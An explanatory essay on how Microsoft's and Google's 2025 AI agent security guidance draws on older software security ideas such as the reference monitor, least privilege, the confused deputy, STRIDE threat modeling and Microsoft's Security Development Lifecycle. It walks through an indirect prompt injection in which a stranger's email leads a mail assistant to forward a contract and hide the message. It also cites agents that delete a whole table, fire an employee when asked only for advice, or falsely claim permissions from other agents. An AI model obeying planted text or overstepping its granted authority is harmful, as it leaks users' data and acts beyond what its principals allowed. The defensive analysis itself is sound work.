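# How Google's and Microsoft's AI agent security guidance grew out of software security engineering

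## Two agent security documents from 2025 and the ideas they assume

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools to reach a goal a user has set. The tools might send email, query a database, change files or operate a web browser. In spring 2025 Microsoft and Google each published guidance on securing such systems. Both documents use ideas that engineers developed for ordinary software, some dating back to the early 1970s.

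Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses, released *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* on April 24, 2025. In it, Bryan, Severi and colleagues catalogue the ways agents fail and sort each failure by whether it concerns security or safety and whether it is new with agents. They drew on their own attacks on Microsoft's agents, discussions with groups across the company and interviews with outside developers. Microsoft offered the list to engineers, security and safety staff, and corporate risk managers. It advised engineers to use the list in addition to the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), its mandatory process for adding security work to each phase of building software. The team concludes that many of the failures are so basic to how agents work that developers have to deal with them at the design stage. In June 2026, it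 added seven more failures to the list in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*.

Google followed in May 2025 with *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, which Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) wrote for developers of agent products. They argue that a secure agent needs both fixed rules and the model's own judgment, because the fixed rules of conventional software are too blunt for agents and a model's judgment is too easy to manipulate. They base this approach on three principles: an agent should have a human controller, limited powers and observable actions. They write that Google is already implementing the approach, but Díaz and Olive (2025) call it an "aspirational framework" in the abstract, so some of it was probably still a plan.

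### Agents and prompt injection

Both companies used existing meanings of "agent." Bryan and colleagues started from the World Economic Forum's wording, "autonomous systems that sense and act upon their environment to achieve goals." Díaz and colleagues write that "agents act," in contrast to language models that mainly generate content.

When a user makes a request, the agent's software combines it with the developer's standing instructions, stored memory and any messages or documents relevant to the task, and passes all of it to a language model as one prompt. The model produces a plan and picks a tool. The software runs the tool and returns the result to the model for the next round.

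When a chatbot gets something wrong, a person still has to read the answer and act on it. An agent can act on its mistake without a person in between. Bryan and colleagues give the example of a user who is discussing one record in a database table and tells the agent to "get rid of it." The agent deletes the whole table, whereas a chatbot with the same misunderstanding would have given bad advice. Díaz and colleagues add that the possible damage grows with the agent's permissions, and that an early mistake can compound when the agent plans in rounds.

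An outsider can also cause the mistake on purpose. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarize the morning's messages. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward the latest contract to an outside address and omit the message from the summary. The assistant has permission to read and send mail, so it forwards the contract. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. Microsoft calls this indirect form XPIA, for cross-domain prompt injection.

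The attack works because the stranger's line and the user's request reach the model in the same prompt. Díaz and colleagues recommend that developers put markers around the untrusted part, but they concede that current language models do not rigorously separate the parts of a prompt. Bryan and colleagues considered this attack potentially the most significant failure of agents, since many agents are used mostly to read outside material. After another year of attacking deployed agents, Microsoft still found it the most reliable way to compromise them.

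### Older ideas about authority

The email assistant had every permission it used, but someone without those permissions got the benefit of them. Computer security has a long literature on this problem.

This history begins with shared computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of a panel that the US Air Force convened because it wanted people with different security clearances to use one machine at the same time. The usual defense was to lock the room, protect the communication lines and clear every user for the most secret material on the machine. The panel worried instead about a hostile user who already had legitimate access. Commercial systems had little to stop such a user, because their designers had assumed a friendly setting and added controls "to contain accidents or errors."

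The panel proposed the reference monitor, a checkpoint between programs and everything they might access. Each time a program tries to read a file, change data or run another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the monitor, that every access go through it, and that it be small enough to analyze and test completely.

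These requirements are harder to meet than they look, as Anderson showed with a Honeywell system of the time. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs had to call the supervisor, the core of the operating system, to do input and output. Most of the supervisor ran with the memory check switched off, so some accesses bypassed the monitor. Treating the supervisor itself as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because it had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

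Anderson also had a low opinion of "tiger teams", groups that broke into systems to test them. These teams could find flaws, but a failure to break in didn't show that a system was secure, because any flaws the team missed were still there. The same objection applies to using present-day red teams to certify a system as secure, but much less to using them to collect examples of failure, as Microsoft did.

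Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder turned this kind of experience into eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Two of the principles recur throughout the agent guidance.

Least privilege is the rule that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." An assistant that only summarizes mail needs permission to read it, not to send it. Without permission to send, the assistant couldn't send out the contract even if the stranger's line in the example above misled the model. But people also want assistants that summarize a document and send the summary on, and that job requires the dangerous combination.

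Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. It is close to Anderson's requirement that nothing bypass the monitor. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which is a problem for agents. An operating system can usually identify which user started a program. But when an agent asks to send an email, the request always comes from the agent, and whether the user or a stranger's message prompted it depends on what happened inside the model. A system can therefore check every action an agent takes without being able to determine who prompted it.

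Norm Hardy named this situation in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates users' code, kept statistics in a file in its own directory, and the staff had given it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler for this purpose. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write in the directory and let it overwrite the billing records.

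Hardy argues that no line of the compiler was at fault. The code that wrote debugging output was correct when written and became wrong when someone later added the license. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own license and the user who ran it, but no way to specify which one to use for a given file. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority by someone who lacks that authority. Anderson (1972) had already noted the underlying condition in the second volume of the panel's study. On most systems, a service routine could not determine who was calling it, and so could not judge whether the request was proper.

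Tymshare first tried a command that let a program switch between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file, and a user without a token for the billing records could not direct output to them.

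The email assistant fits the description because it holds the user's authority and takes direction from a stranger. Hardy's remedy works less well here than it would for the compiler, which had separate code for statistics and for debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right token to each. A language model working from a mixed prompt has no such separation. If it legitimately holds tokens for both the contract and the outgoing mail, it can still combine them at a stranger's suggestion. Microsoft used Hardy's term in the 2026 revision for agents that gain extra permissions from other agents by making false claims about themselves. It notes that the confusion in those cases comes from natural language instead of system calls.

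To find such places before an attacker does, engineers usually draw the system and mark its trust boundaries, the lines where data or control passes between parts with different privileges. For example, anyone can write to an inbox but only the user can command the assistant, so a boundary runs between the inbox and the assistant, and whatever crosses it deserves suspicion. Bryan and colleagues want developers to settle these boundaries during design and to put some inside the agent's memory, so that the agent does not blindly trust what it stored earlier. A diagram cannot create a boundary inside the prompt, where trusted and untrusted text appear together.

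Defense in depth means using independent layers of protection, so that one failure does not defeat the whole. Díaz and colleagues take the idea from a book on secure and reliable systems by their own company, Google, which uses App Engine as an example. App Engine runs code from outside customers on Google's machines. Engineers replaced risky built-in functions with safe versions, then audited the language software for memory bugs. They assumed they had missed some, so they compiled the Python version into a restricted form that blocked many attacks exploiting such bugs. They did not fully trust that form either, so they added a filter that shut a program down when it made an unexpected call to the operating system. Over the next five years, a few intruders got through a weak point in the language software, and the remaining layers contained them.

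This is Google's account of its own product, and the intruders turned out to be security researchers, so it is a friendly test. Still, it shows that the layers work only if they fail for different reasons. An AI model that screens an agent's input for attacks may not meet that condition, because text that fools the agent could also fool the screening model.

### Security, safety and accidents

All of this assumes some idea of what counts as harm. Saltzer and Schroeder, following specialists such as Anderson, listed three kinds of violation: an unauthorized person reads information, changes it, or prevents others from using it, for example by firing a bullet into the computer. These violate what security engineers now call confidentiality, integrity and availability, respectively. Forwarding the contract violates confidentiality.

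In this tradition, security concerns harm caused by an adversary, while safety concerns harm from any cause, including accidents. The distinction was never strict. Saltzer and Schroeder's definition of protection excludes features that only prevent mistakes, yet they recommended least privilege primarily because it limits the damage from "an accident or error." An assistant cannot misuse a permission it does not have, whether the cause would have been an attack or an accident.

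The two companies distinguish security from safety differently. Bryan and colleagues define security failures as losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and safety failures as those that affect the responsible use of AI, typically by harming users or society. Neither definition includes an attacker, and the resulting classification is a little odd. The agent that deleted the table had misinterpreted its instructions, which they classify as a safety failure, although a missing table looks like a loss of integrity. In another of their examples, also without an attacker, a manager asks an agent with full access to a personnel system for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent fires the employee. They call this excessive agency and classify it as a security failure.

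Google uses the term "rogue action" for any unintended, harmful or policy-violating act by an agent. Díaz and colleagues call rogue actions a "primary security risk" and include cases with no attacker, such as an agent that is told to email Mike about a project and picks the wrong Mike. Microsoft treats this kind of misunderstanding as a safety matter rather than a security one, so the two companies' counts of "security failures" would not be comparable.

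### Descent and resemblance

The 2025 guidance resembles work from the 1970s, but resemblance alone does not show that it came from that work, because people who face the same problem often arrive at the same answer. A citation to the earlier work is evidence that the guidance drew on it, and so is a person who worked on both.

Defense in depth passes this test easily, because Díaz and colleagues footnote the chapter that contains the App Engine story. They also write that they are extending "traditional least privilege", which shows where that idea came from, though not whether any of them had the 1975 paper in mind. The reference monitor is a weaker case. Google's policy engine closely resembles one. It is software outside the model that allows, blocks or asks the user about each action an agent proposes before the action runs, and the model's reasoning cannot alter it. But Díaz and colleagues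 do not cite Anderson, and they admit that rules for a large range of actions become complex and hard to scale, whereas Anderson wanted a mechanism small enough to verify. Without further evidence, the resemblance does not show that the policy engine came from Anderson's idea.

Steven Lipner sat on the Air Force panel behind Anderson's report, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Steven Lipner*. He later created Microsoft's SDL team and led it for many years, according to SAFECode's *Leadership*. Bryan and colleagues cite the SDL as part of the grounding for their taxonomy. Lipner and the SDL therefore provide a documented link between the 1972 report and Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy, but this does not establish that anyone on the AI Red Team was thinking of the reference monitor.

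## STRIDE threat modeling at Microsoft, 1999 to 2008

The SDL requires product teams to write a threat model, a structured account of what a system is, what can go wrong with it and what the team will do about it. Microsoft's method for this is older than the SDL. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), an internal memo dated April 1, asked every product team to look for six types of threat at the design stage: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The initials spell STRIDE.

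People at Microsoft had thought about threats before 1999. Adam Shostack, who later ran threat modeling for the SDL team, argues in Dark Reading's *20 Years of STRIDE* that Kohnfelder and Garg's memo was the first to structure the search for them. Shostack had co-written a paper on smart card security around the same time, and he describes it as experts sharing what they had worked out. Kohnfelder and Garg instead wanted to help other people find the problems themselves. Their memo ran in an internal journal and did not become public until about a decade later.

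### Threats with and without an attacker

Kohnfelder and Garg define a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that can have an undesirable effect on a system's resources, such as a crash or a stranger reading a sensitive file. A vulnerability is an "unfortunate characteristic" that makes the threat possible, such as a missing permission check. They use "attack" only for "a malicious intruder" exploiting a vulnerability to bring the threat about.

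Under these definitions, a threat can come true without an attack, and some of the memo's examples fit this reading. Kohnfelder and Garg's examples of tampering include a program that corrupts data through its own mistakes, such as dividing by zero. Their examples of repudiation include a user who deletes sensitive files "inadvertently or maliciously" on a system that keeps no record of it. But most of the memo is about hackers and intruders, so a team working through it would mostly have found attacks.

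The memo does not pair its categories with security properties. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues (2006), in *Threat Modeling*, an article for outside developers, supplied the pairs:

| Threat | What happens | Property violated |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone impersonates a user, program or site | Authentication |
| Tampering | Someone improperly changes data or code | Integrity |
| Repudiation | Someone denies an action and nobody can prove otherwise | Non-repudiation |
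| Information disclosure | Someone sees information they have no right to see | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service | Someone makes the system unavailable or unusable | Availability |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains powers without authorization | Authorization |

Integrity, confidentiality and availability correspond to the three kinds of violation that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in 1975. Hernan and colleagues name Saltzer and Schroeder and summarize their design principles, so in this case the link is also documented.

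The STRIDE categories overlap a good deal. David LeBlanc, a Microsoft security engineer, pointed out in a 2007 post that elevation of privilege tends to make most of the others possible, since someone who becomes an administrator can also read, change and shut down whatever they like. eSecurity Planet's *Which Threat Risk Model Is Right for Your Organization?* (2016) quotes him as saying that STRIDE is still useful because it focuses the debate about a specific problem.

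One example of elevation of privilege in the memo is a server that fails to "impersonate" its client, that is, to take on the user's identity before acting on the user's request. The server then acts with its own, greater authority, and an unauthorized user gets the benefit of it. This is Hardy's confused deputy, although Kohnfelder and Garg do not mention him.

### The rogue administrator

Kohnfelder and Garg end the memo with several threats that they say software cannot completely address and that also need policies and procedures. Three of them involve someone or something the system already trusts.

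In privilege misuse, a user with administrative rights does something that breaks security procedures, such as browsing an untrusted website. This was very common on PCs, where people often worked without logging in and so had full rights all the time. A rogue administrator is worse. Kohnfelder and Garg write that administrators typically have "godlike powers" over Microsoft's products, and that if one turns against the system "there is very little we can do" to protect it. In trust abuse, a product from a trusted source violates the user's privacy, for example by sending a profile back to the vendor without asking. They name Microsoft as one such source and say the violation may be intentional or unintentional.

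They also remark that the rogue administrator "attack" is more often unintentional, which contradicts their definition of an attack. The slip is understandable because when an administrator wrecks a system, the access checks pass whether or not the damage was intended.

STRIDE can still describe the damage a rogue administrator does. Hernan and colleagues define integrity as data changing only "in appropriate ways by appropriate people", and a rogue administrator is an appropriate person who changes data inappropriately. The usual remedies help less. In CODE Magazine's *Threat Modeling* in 2002, Michael Howard, LeBlanc's co-author on a Microsoft book about secure code, listed strong authentication against spoofing, strong authorization against tampering, and encryption and access controls against disclosure. A rogue administrator has already logged in correctly and is authorized. Secure logging,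 Howard's remedy for repudiation, would at least leave a record, but Johansson warned in *Revisiting the 10 Immutable Laws of Security, Part 2* in 2008 that a malicious administrator can hide the traces or make someone else look responsible.

Johansson also applied this point to software. He argued that a computer treats any program running with an administrator's authority as an administrator, and by extension whoever wrote the program, whether or not the user meant to run it. The email assistant in the earlier example also has valid authority, but over one person's mail instead of a whole machine.

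The main remaining remedy is to reduce the authority. Kohnfelder and Garg pointed to Restricted Tokens and RunAs, two Windows 2000 features that let people do everyday work without administrative rights. Johansson saw promise in mandatory access control, where the system enforces rules outside the administrator's immediate control, though administrators could usually find a way around the versions that existed then. He added that an administrator under such limits would arguably no longer be an administrator. Such limits are less of a problem for other trusted components, since few need unlimited power to function.

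Microsoft generally did not count harm by an administrator as a vulnerability. On a Microsoft developer blog, Raymond Chen dismissed a report that a program would load a malicious file placed in a Windows system directory. Writing to that directory already requires administrator rights, so the supposed attacker "got from administrator to… administrator." The person who reported it had argued that nearly all malware obtains those rights early. Chen's rule makes sense for deciding what to patch, but it also keeps this kind of harm out of Microsoft's vulnerability records, which affects the method the company built from them.

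### From a diagram to a list of threats

Microsoft went through many versions of threat modeling after 1999. Some had as many as eleven steps, and many of the people using them had little training. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008), Shostack guessed that most had received at most two hours of training in the previous few years. Early teams brainstormed, which may work for experts. Others were told to "think like an attacker", but this meant nothing to many of them, a problem Shostack liked to illustrate by challenging security experts to think like a professional chef.

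His paper describes a four-step method: draw the system, list the threats, decide what to do about each one, and check the result. The method starts from the software, without asking who might attack it. In *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process*, a magazine column from the same year, Shostack wrote that starting from the attacker works well against a foreign army with a known doctrine but less well against loosely organized, anonymous hackers. A company whose software runs everywhere also struggles to estimate who will attack each customer.

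The drawing is a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. A process is running code, a data store holds data at rest, a data flow carries data between elements, and an external entity is a person or system outside the team's control. Microsoft added trust boundaries, drawn as dotted lines. Shostack says a typical diagram has 10 to 150 elements.

A small web mail server, for example, lets users read and send mail, and exchanges messages with outside mail servers. A first diagram of it might have two external entities (the users and the outside servers), one process (the web mail program) and two data stores (the mailboxes and an activity log). Hernan and colleagues give rules for spotting a bad diagram, one of which is that every data store needs a reader. Nobody reads the log in this diagram, so an administrator has to be added as a third external entity. Another rule is that data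 cannot move directly between a person and a data store, so the administrator has to read the log through the program. If data flows both ways between the program and each of the other five elements, there are ten flows. A trust boundary separates the program and its stores from the three external entities.

The next step is "STRIDE per element." Each kind of element tends to suffer from particular threats, so the team checks only those:

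| Kind of element | In the web mail server | Threats to check | Number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | Users, outside mail servers, administrator | Spoofing, repudiation | 6 |
| Process | Web mail program | All six | 6 |
| Data store | Mailboxes, log | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service; also repudiation for the log | 7 |
| Data flow | Ten flows | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 30 |

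This comes to 49 checks for a very simple product. Many cover familiar threats. A thief could log in with a stolen password, which is spoofing. A user could send an abusive message and deny it, which is repudiation. The chart Shostack used to teach the method gives "I didn't send that email" as an example. An eavesdropper could read messages in transit. Someone could fill the mailboxes until the server stops accepting mail, or delete the log to hide what they did.

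Spoofing also covers forged senders. Howard gives the example of a message that appears to come from the chief executive and gives all employees the day off. He notes that an attacker who can send such a message does not need to elevate privileges.

The program itself needs the most care. A malformed message might exploit a bug and run the attacker's code with the program's authority. A user might also alter a web address to request a message from another person's mailbox. Because the program can open every mailbox, it will return the message unless it checks who made the request. This is the missing impersonation flaw described in the 1999 memo.

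### Fixing and checking

Shostack's third step has four options, in order of preference. The first is a redesign that removes the threat. For the mailbox problem, the team could take away the program's standing access to every mailbox and have it open each one with the identity of the logged-in user. The second is a standard defense, such as an access control list, which records who may open which mailbox. The third is a defense the team invents itself, which Shostack says to use with caution. The fourth is to accept the risk, if company policy allows it. Accepting the mailbox risk would be hard to defend, but Kohnfelder and Garg had already conceded that a team can reasonably leave some denial of service threats alone, as long as it identifies them and gives its reasons.

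Shostack recommends recording threats as bugs and defenses as features, because developers already know how to handle both.

In the last step, the team checks that the diagram matches the final code, that the model lists the threats to each element, that someone has reviewed the whole model, and that each threat has a defense. If a developer has connected the mail server to an outside calendar service since the team drew the diagram, the diagram is missing an external entity and two flows, and the team has eight more threats to check.

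None of this proves that the system is secure. Hernan and colleagues admit that parts that are safe separately may not be safe together, and that threats frequently appear only when systems are combined. Combining them often breaks an assumption behind one of the parts, as when a company connects a system to the internet that was designed to stay offline.

### Cost and evidence

LeBlanc thought Microsoft was doing too much threat modeling. In *Threat Modeling the Bold Button is Boring*, a 2007 post on a Microsoft blog, he wrote that if he could drop one part of the SDL for most of the Office desktop programs, it would be threat modeling. One Office team had modeled a feature that suppressed an annoying warning about locked documents. A manager spent a couple of hours on the threat model, and six people spent an hour reviewing it. They found no threats, and LeBlanc put the cost at $1,600,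 based on a guess of $200 an hour.

He also worked through an example in which threat modeling removes 90% of design flaws. If design flaws are half of a product's vulnerabilities, 55% of the vulnerabilities remain, and he considered that reduction worth the effort. If they are only a tenth, 91% remain, and the team would do better to improve its code. The numbers are made up, but the argument is sound, and the right amount of threat modeling depends on the product.

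A commenter under the post complained that STRIDE per element had caused an "explosion of threats." In conference slides, Shostack (2008) lowered the minimum to checking only the elements that touch a trust boundary. For the web mail server, this would drop the two data stores and the four flows inside the boundary, along with the question of who can delete the log, and leave 30 checks.

The evidence that the method works comes mostly from the people who ran it. Howard reported that threat analysis found about half of the security bugs, including complex design bugs that teams were unlikely to find any other way. Hernan and colleagues wrote that nearly every team that used STRIDE found a design problem it might otherwise have missed until much later. Neither compared these teams with similar ones that used another method. When a reviewer asked Shostack for evidence that Microsoft's approaches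 were the right ones, he replied, "I make no such claim," and claimed only that they were useful.

### DREAD

STRIDE does not rank the threats it finds. In 2002 Howard and LeBlanc added a scoring system called DREAD, which stands for damage potential, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026), a team rates a threat from 0 to 10 on each of the five and adds up the ratings.

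Shostack objected in 2008 that DREAD "seems to add numbers without defining their scales", so that a judgment looks like a calculation. He later expanded on this in *The DREAD Pirates*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog. Different people give the same bug different scores because nobody has established what separates a 6 from a 7. If a team fixes everything that averages above 6.5, whether a bug gets fixed can depend on that difference.

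A bug's discoverability rating can jump from 1 to 10 overnight if someone publishes the bug. That alone adds 1.8 to the average of the five ratings, enough to raise the score from 5.5, at which the team would have left the bug alone, to 7.3. Microsoft repeatedly found that DREAD scores did not match the ratings from the system it used for bugs reported from outside, and it eventually switched to a "bug bar", which sets severity by the type of bug.

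LeBlanc also conceded that adding the scores can give a trivial nuisance the same total as a catastrophic flaw. A nuisance that scores 1 for damage and 10 for everything else gets 41 points, as does a catastrophic flaw that scores 1 for discoverability and 10 for everything else.

### What the method misses

The table of threats per element comes from unpublished work by Hernan and Howard. They analyzed entries in CVE, the public catalog of known vulnerabilities, and cases at the Microsoft Security Response Center. Shostack makes "no claim of universal applicability" for the table. He says it focuses on the problems for which Microsoft issues updates, and that other organizations might extend or replace it.

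This probably explains why the table omits the rogue administrator. If Microsoft does not count harm by an administrator as a vulnerability, it issues no update for it, and few such cases would have been in the records that Hernan and Howard analyzed. The 1999 memo at least instructed teams to state whether their product addressed the problem, but a team that only fills in the table would not be prompted to consider it.

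STRIDE has no category for some kinds of harm, including physical harm. *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (University of Wisconsin-Madison, 2025), a chapter from a textbook co-written by the person who put together the STRIDE acronym, gives the example of a medical device that injures a patient because of a configuration error. The chapter suggests adding another D, for "damage" or "danger," to cover such cases.

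Shostack considered people especially hard to model. The table's two checks for a person are whether someone else could impersonate them and whether they could deny what they did. Neither covers whether someone could persuade them to make a mistake. He blamed phishing on both weak authentication of emails, websites and users and a failure to model people. He called how engineers should do that modeling an open problem. For example, a stranger could email a user of the web mail server from a genuine address and ask for a contract. Even if the team had a good answer to all 49 checks, the user, or an AI agent reading their mail, might still send it.

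## Trustworthy Computing and the Security Development Lifecycle, 2002 to 2024

STRIDE gave Microsoft's product teams a way to look for threats, but the company only made threat modeling mandatory when it launched the SDL in 2004. A major reason for the change was two worms, Code Red and Nimda, programs that spread by themselves between vulnerable computers. They hit Microsoft products in 2001, and some customers began to reconsider using the company's web server, Internet Information Services (IIS).

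### The Gates memo

Michael Howard was then on a small team that helped Windows developers secure their features. In recollections that Microsoft published in 2022, he writes that this approach worked well but could not scale, and that developers kept asking the same questions. He and David LeBlanc wrote a book to answer them. In October 2001 the group building .NET, Microsoft's new platform for software and web services, showed Howard some security bugs it had found. The bugs were serious enough that the group paused development, trained everyone and looked for more. That December, Howard spent two hours explaining vulnerabilities to Bill Gates, the company's chairman and chief software architect, and gave him a copy of the book.

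On January 15, 2002, Gates emailed all of Microsoft's employees, about 50,000 people by the company's count. He called Trustworthy Computing "the highest priority for all the work we are doing." His reasons were largely commercial. He argued that businesses would not move to .NET if they did not trust it, and that new features "won't matter unless customers trust our software." When employees had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem, he wrote, "we need to choose security." He also called for products that were secure as installed, security training for all developers, and intensive security reviews in the Windows division and then throughout the company.

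Gates described trustworthiness as "a much broader concept than security" that also included availability and privacy and extended to customer support and business practices. He wanted computing to become as dependable as electricity, water and the telephone. He defined security broadly too. He wanted customers' data "used or modified only in appropriate ways", which would cover accidents as well as attacks.

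Reactions outside the company were mixed. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the memo in full and mocked it. Gates had praised a change to Outlook that stopped email viruses, and the article pointed out that Microsoft had made this simple change only after years of public humiliation.

In *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002), Schneier and Shostack asked how anyone would know whether Microsoft was serious about Trustworthy Computing. They proposed changes that outsiders could verify, such as installing fewer features by default, running server programs without administrator rights and keeping better audit records. Shostack had not yet joined Microsoft.

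Their first recommendation was to separate data from code. Email viruses were impossible when email was only text, they wrote, and became possible when Microsoft's mail programs started to execute commands inside messages. The remedy was to remove that feature. Prompt injection is a similar problem, because the text of a message can again control the program that reads it. The same remedy would not work, because an assistant must act on written language to be useful, whereas a mail program can do its job without scripting.

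### Security work at each phase

In early 2002 Microsoft ran "security pushes", in which entire product teams took training, modeled threats, reviewed code and tested it for flaws. The first came late in the development of Windows Server 2003. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the pushes as a compressed version of work that belongs in every phase of a project. The Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) spread that work across those phases. It applied to software "that needs to withstand malicious attack", a narrower scope than that of the Trustworthy Computing memo.

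The mandate covered any product that would handle personal data, run in an organization or connect to a network. It exempted few products other than stand-alone programs such as games for very young children.

Training comes before the first phase. Lipner and Howard complained that even graduates who had studied security were more likely to know about cryptography than about buffer overruns, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it. Microsoft therefore required its engineers to take a security course every year.

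In the requirements phase, a central security team assigns each product an advisor, known inside Microsoft as the "security buddy", who stays with it until release. In the design phase, the product team identifies the parts that must work correctly for the software to be secure, documents the attack surface (everything the software exposes to attackers), and writes the threat model. The central team considered threat modeling the most important part of the SDL. They admitted that bug counts understate its value, because the counts leave out bugs that good design prevents. Two years later, in *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Building More Secure Software*, Howard answered "everything" to the question of which part was most important.

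During implementation, developers use static analysis tools, which scan source code for errors without running it. They also use fuzzing, which feeds a program malformed input to see whether it breaks. People still review code by hand because the tools miss some errors.

The security push is part of the verification phase. Lipner and Howard acknowledge that this placement was accidental, since Windows Server 2003 was at that stage when the 2002 decision came. They kept it there because a late push also covers old code carried over from earlier versions. Howard later argued that most of the danger lay in this old code, and that the age of code predicted vulnerabilities better than its length or complexity.

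The central team conducts a Final Security Review, usually two to six months before the software is finished. It begins with a questionnaire and an interview. The reviewers recheck bugs that the product team first labeled as security problems and then dismissed, and they test whether the product withstands attacks recently reported against similar software. For a major version, they also try to break into the product. If they find many flaws, the product team has to return to the phase where it should have caught them.

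Lipner and Howard saw little value in penetration testing as a way to make software secure. In 1972, Anderson's panel, on which Lipner served, held the same opinion of tiger teams, groups assigned to break into systems. In the SDL, a penetration test mostly shows whether the earlier security work was done well.

The response phase begins after release. The team fixes flaws that outsiders report, asks why the process missed them, and updates its tools and training accordingly.

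### The bug bar and the release decision

Microsoft used the bug bar, the table of severities that replaced DREAD, to decide which flaws mattered in a review before release. DREAD scores could depend on who assigned them. Sullivan (2010), in *Add a Security Bug Bar to Microsoft Team Foundation Server 2010*, gives the example of a web application flaw that a developer scores at 3.8 and a tester at 10.

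With the bug bar, the person filing the bug picks its STRIDE category, says whether it affects a server or a user's own machine, and describes who could exploit it and how far the effects reach. The table then supplies one of four severities. Applied to the web mail server from the previous section, Sullivan's sample table would give ratings like these:

| Flaw | Category | Severity |
|---|---|---|
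| A stranger without an account can run code on the server | Elevation of privilege | Critical |
| A logged-in user gains powers over other people's mailboxes | Elevation of privilege | Important |
| A stranger can briefly make a normally configured server unavailable | Denial of service | Moderate |
| An error message reveals random data from memory | Information disclosure | Low |

A team may raise a rating above the table's but may not lower it. Sullivan also rules out factors that a team could reasonably consider for ordinary bugs, such as how close the release date is, because an attacker can exploit the flaw no matter when the team found it.

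The worms of 2001 influenced the highest severity rating. Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)* summarizes a critical server flaw as one that allows "network worms" or lets an attacker take over the server. This focus on outsiders was a change for the field. Lipner (2010) wrote in his conference slides, *The Security Development Lifecycle*, that through the 1980s security "was about insiders." Sullivan's table rates a server flaw as critical if it lets an anonymous outsider gain extra powers, but only as important if it lets a logged-in user do the same. An agent is always logged in, so such a scale may underrate what it can do.

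Accidents are a bigger gap. Sullivan's system gives bugs marked "Not a Security Bug" the lowest rating on the security scale. A team can still rate such a bug as severe in other respects, but it can also weigh the fix against the schedule. An agent deleting a table because it misunderstood its user would probably have fallen into this category.

The table ranks flaws by severity, and the team also needs a threshold for which flaws block a release. In *Simplified Implementation of the Microsoft SDL*, Microsoft (2010) gives the example of a product that may not ship with any known critical or important vulnerability. The team sets the threshold at the start of the project and should never relax it. The security advisor must then certify that the team has met the requirements.

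A product could pass the final review "with exceptions" if it had flaws that the team could not fix in time, for example because they came from an old design. The team logged these flaws and corrected them in the next release. If the advisor and the team could not agree, the advisor could not approve the product. The team then had to either meet whatever requirements it could or take the matter to senior executives.

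In *(Managing) risky business*, Lipner (2018) argues that a product manager and a security manager of equal rank should discuss a known serious flaw. The product manager would have the final authority to accept the risk, and the security manager would make sure that the product manager understands it. The product could still ship with the flaw, but a named person would have to decide that it should.

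People who worked under the SDL got used to checkpoints that a product had to pass, ratings that did not depend on the deadline, and releases that someone had to sign off on. These practices suit software that stays the same between releases, but an agent's behavior also depends on what it reads after release, and a reviewer can examine only a small part of that beforehand.

### Counting security bulletins

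Microsoft measured the results mainly by counting security bulletins, the notices it published when it fixed flaws. Howard reported the first figures in a 2004 Microsoft blog post, quoting a progress report by Gates. *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005) gave a second set of figures for Windows.

| Products compared | Before | After | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
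| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003, critical and important bulletins | 40 | 9 | First 320 days after release |
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003, as Naraine reported | 62 | 24 | Not stated |
| SQL Server 2000, before and after its third service pack | 13 | 3 | 15 months each |
| Exchange 2000, before and after its third service pack | 7 | 1 | 21 months each |

Naraine was writing about a paper by Lipner and Howard, who say its Windows chart covers serious bulletins in the first year after release. If 62 were the total for one year, Microsoft would have had to issue 22 more serious bulletins for Windows 2000 in the last 45 days, after averaging one every eight days until then. That is hard to believe, so the count of 62 probably covers a longer period, includes less serious bulletins, or both.

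How good the result looks depends on why the second count includes more bulletins. The first count fell by 78% from Windows 2000 to Windows Server 2003, but the additional bulletins in the second count fell by only 32%, from 22 to 15. If the additional bulletins came later, the newer system lost much of its advantage after the first 320 days. If they covered minor flaws, the SDL reduced serious flaws much more than minor ones, which is roughly what a process built around severity should do.

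Neither count measures how many flaws the software contained. Microsoft's *Free Guide to Security Updates* says that each new bulletin covers at least one new issue, so one bulletin may cover several. A flaw also appears in a bulletin only after someone finds it, which depends on how many people are looking and how skilled they are. Microsoft had no formal severity ratings when it released Windows 2000, so it rated those bulletins later, when it had an interest in showing that its new process worked. The service pack comparisons have another weakness, because some of the flaws that were easiest to find may have been fixed before the pack came out.

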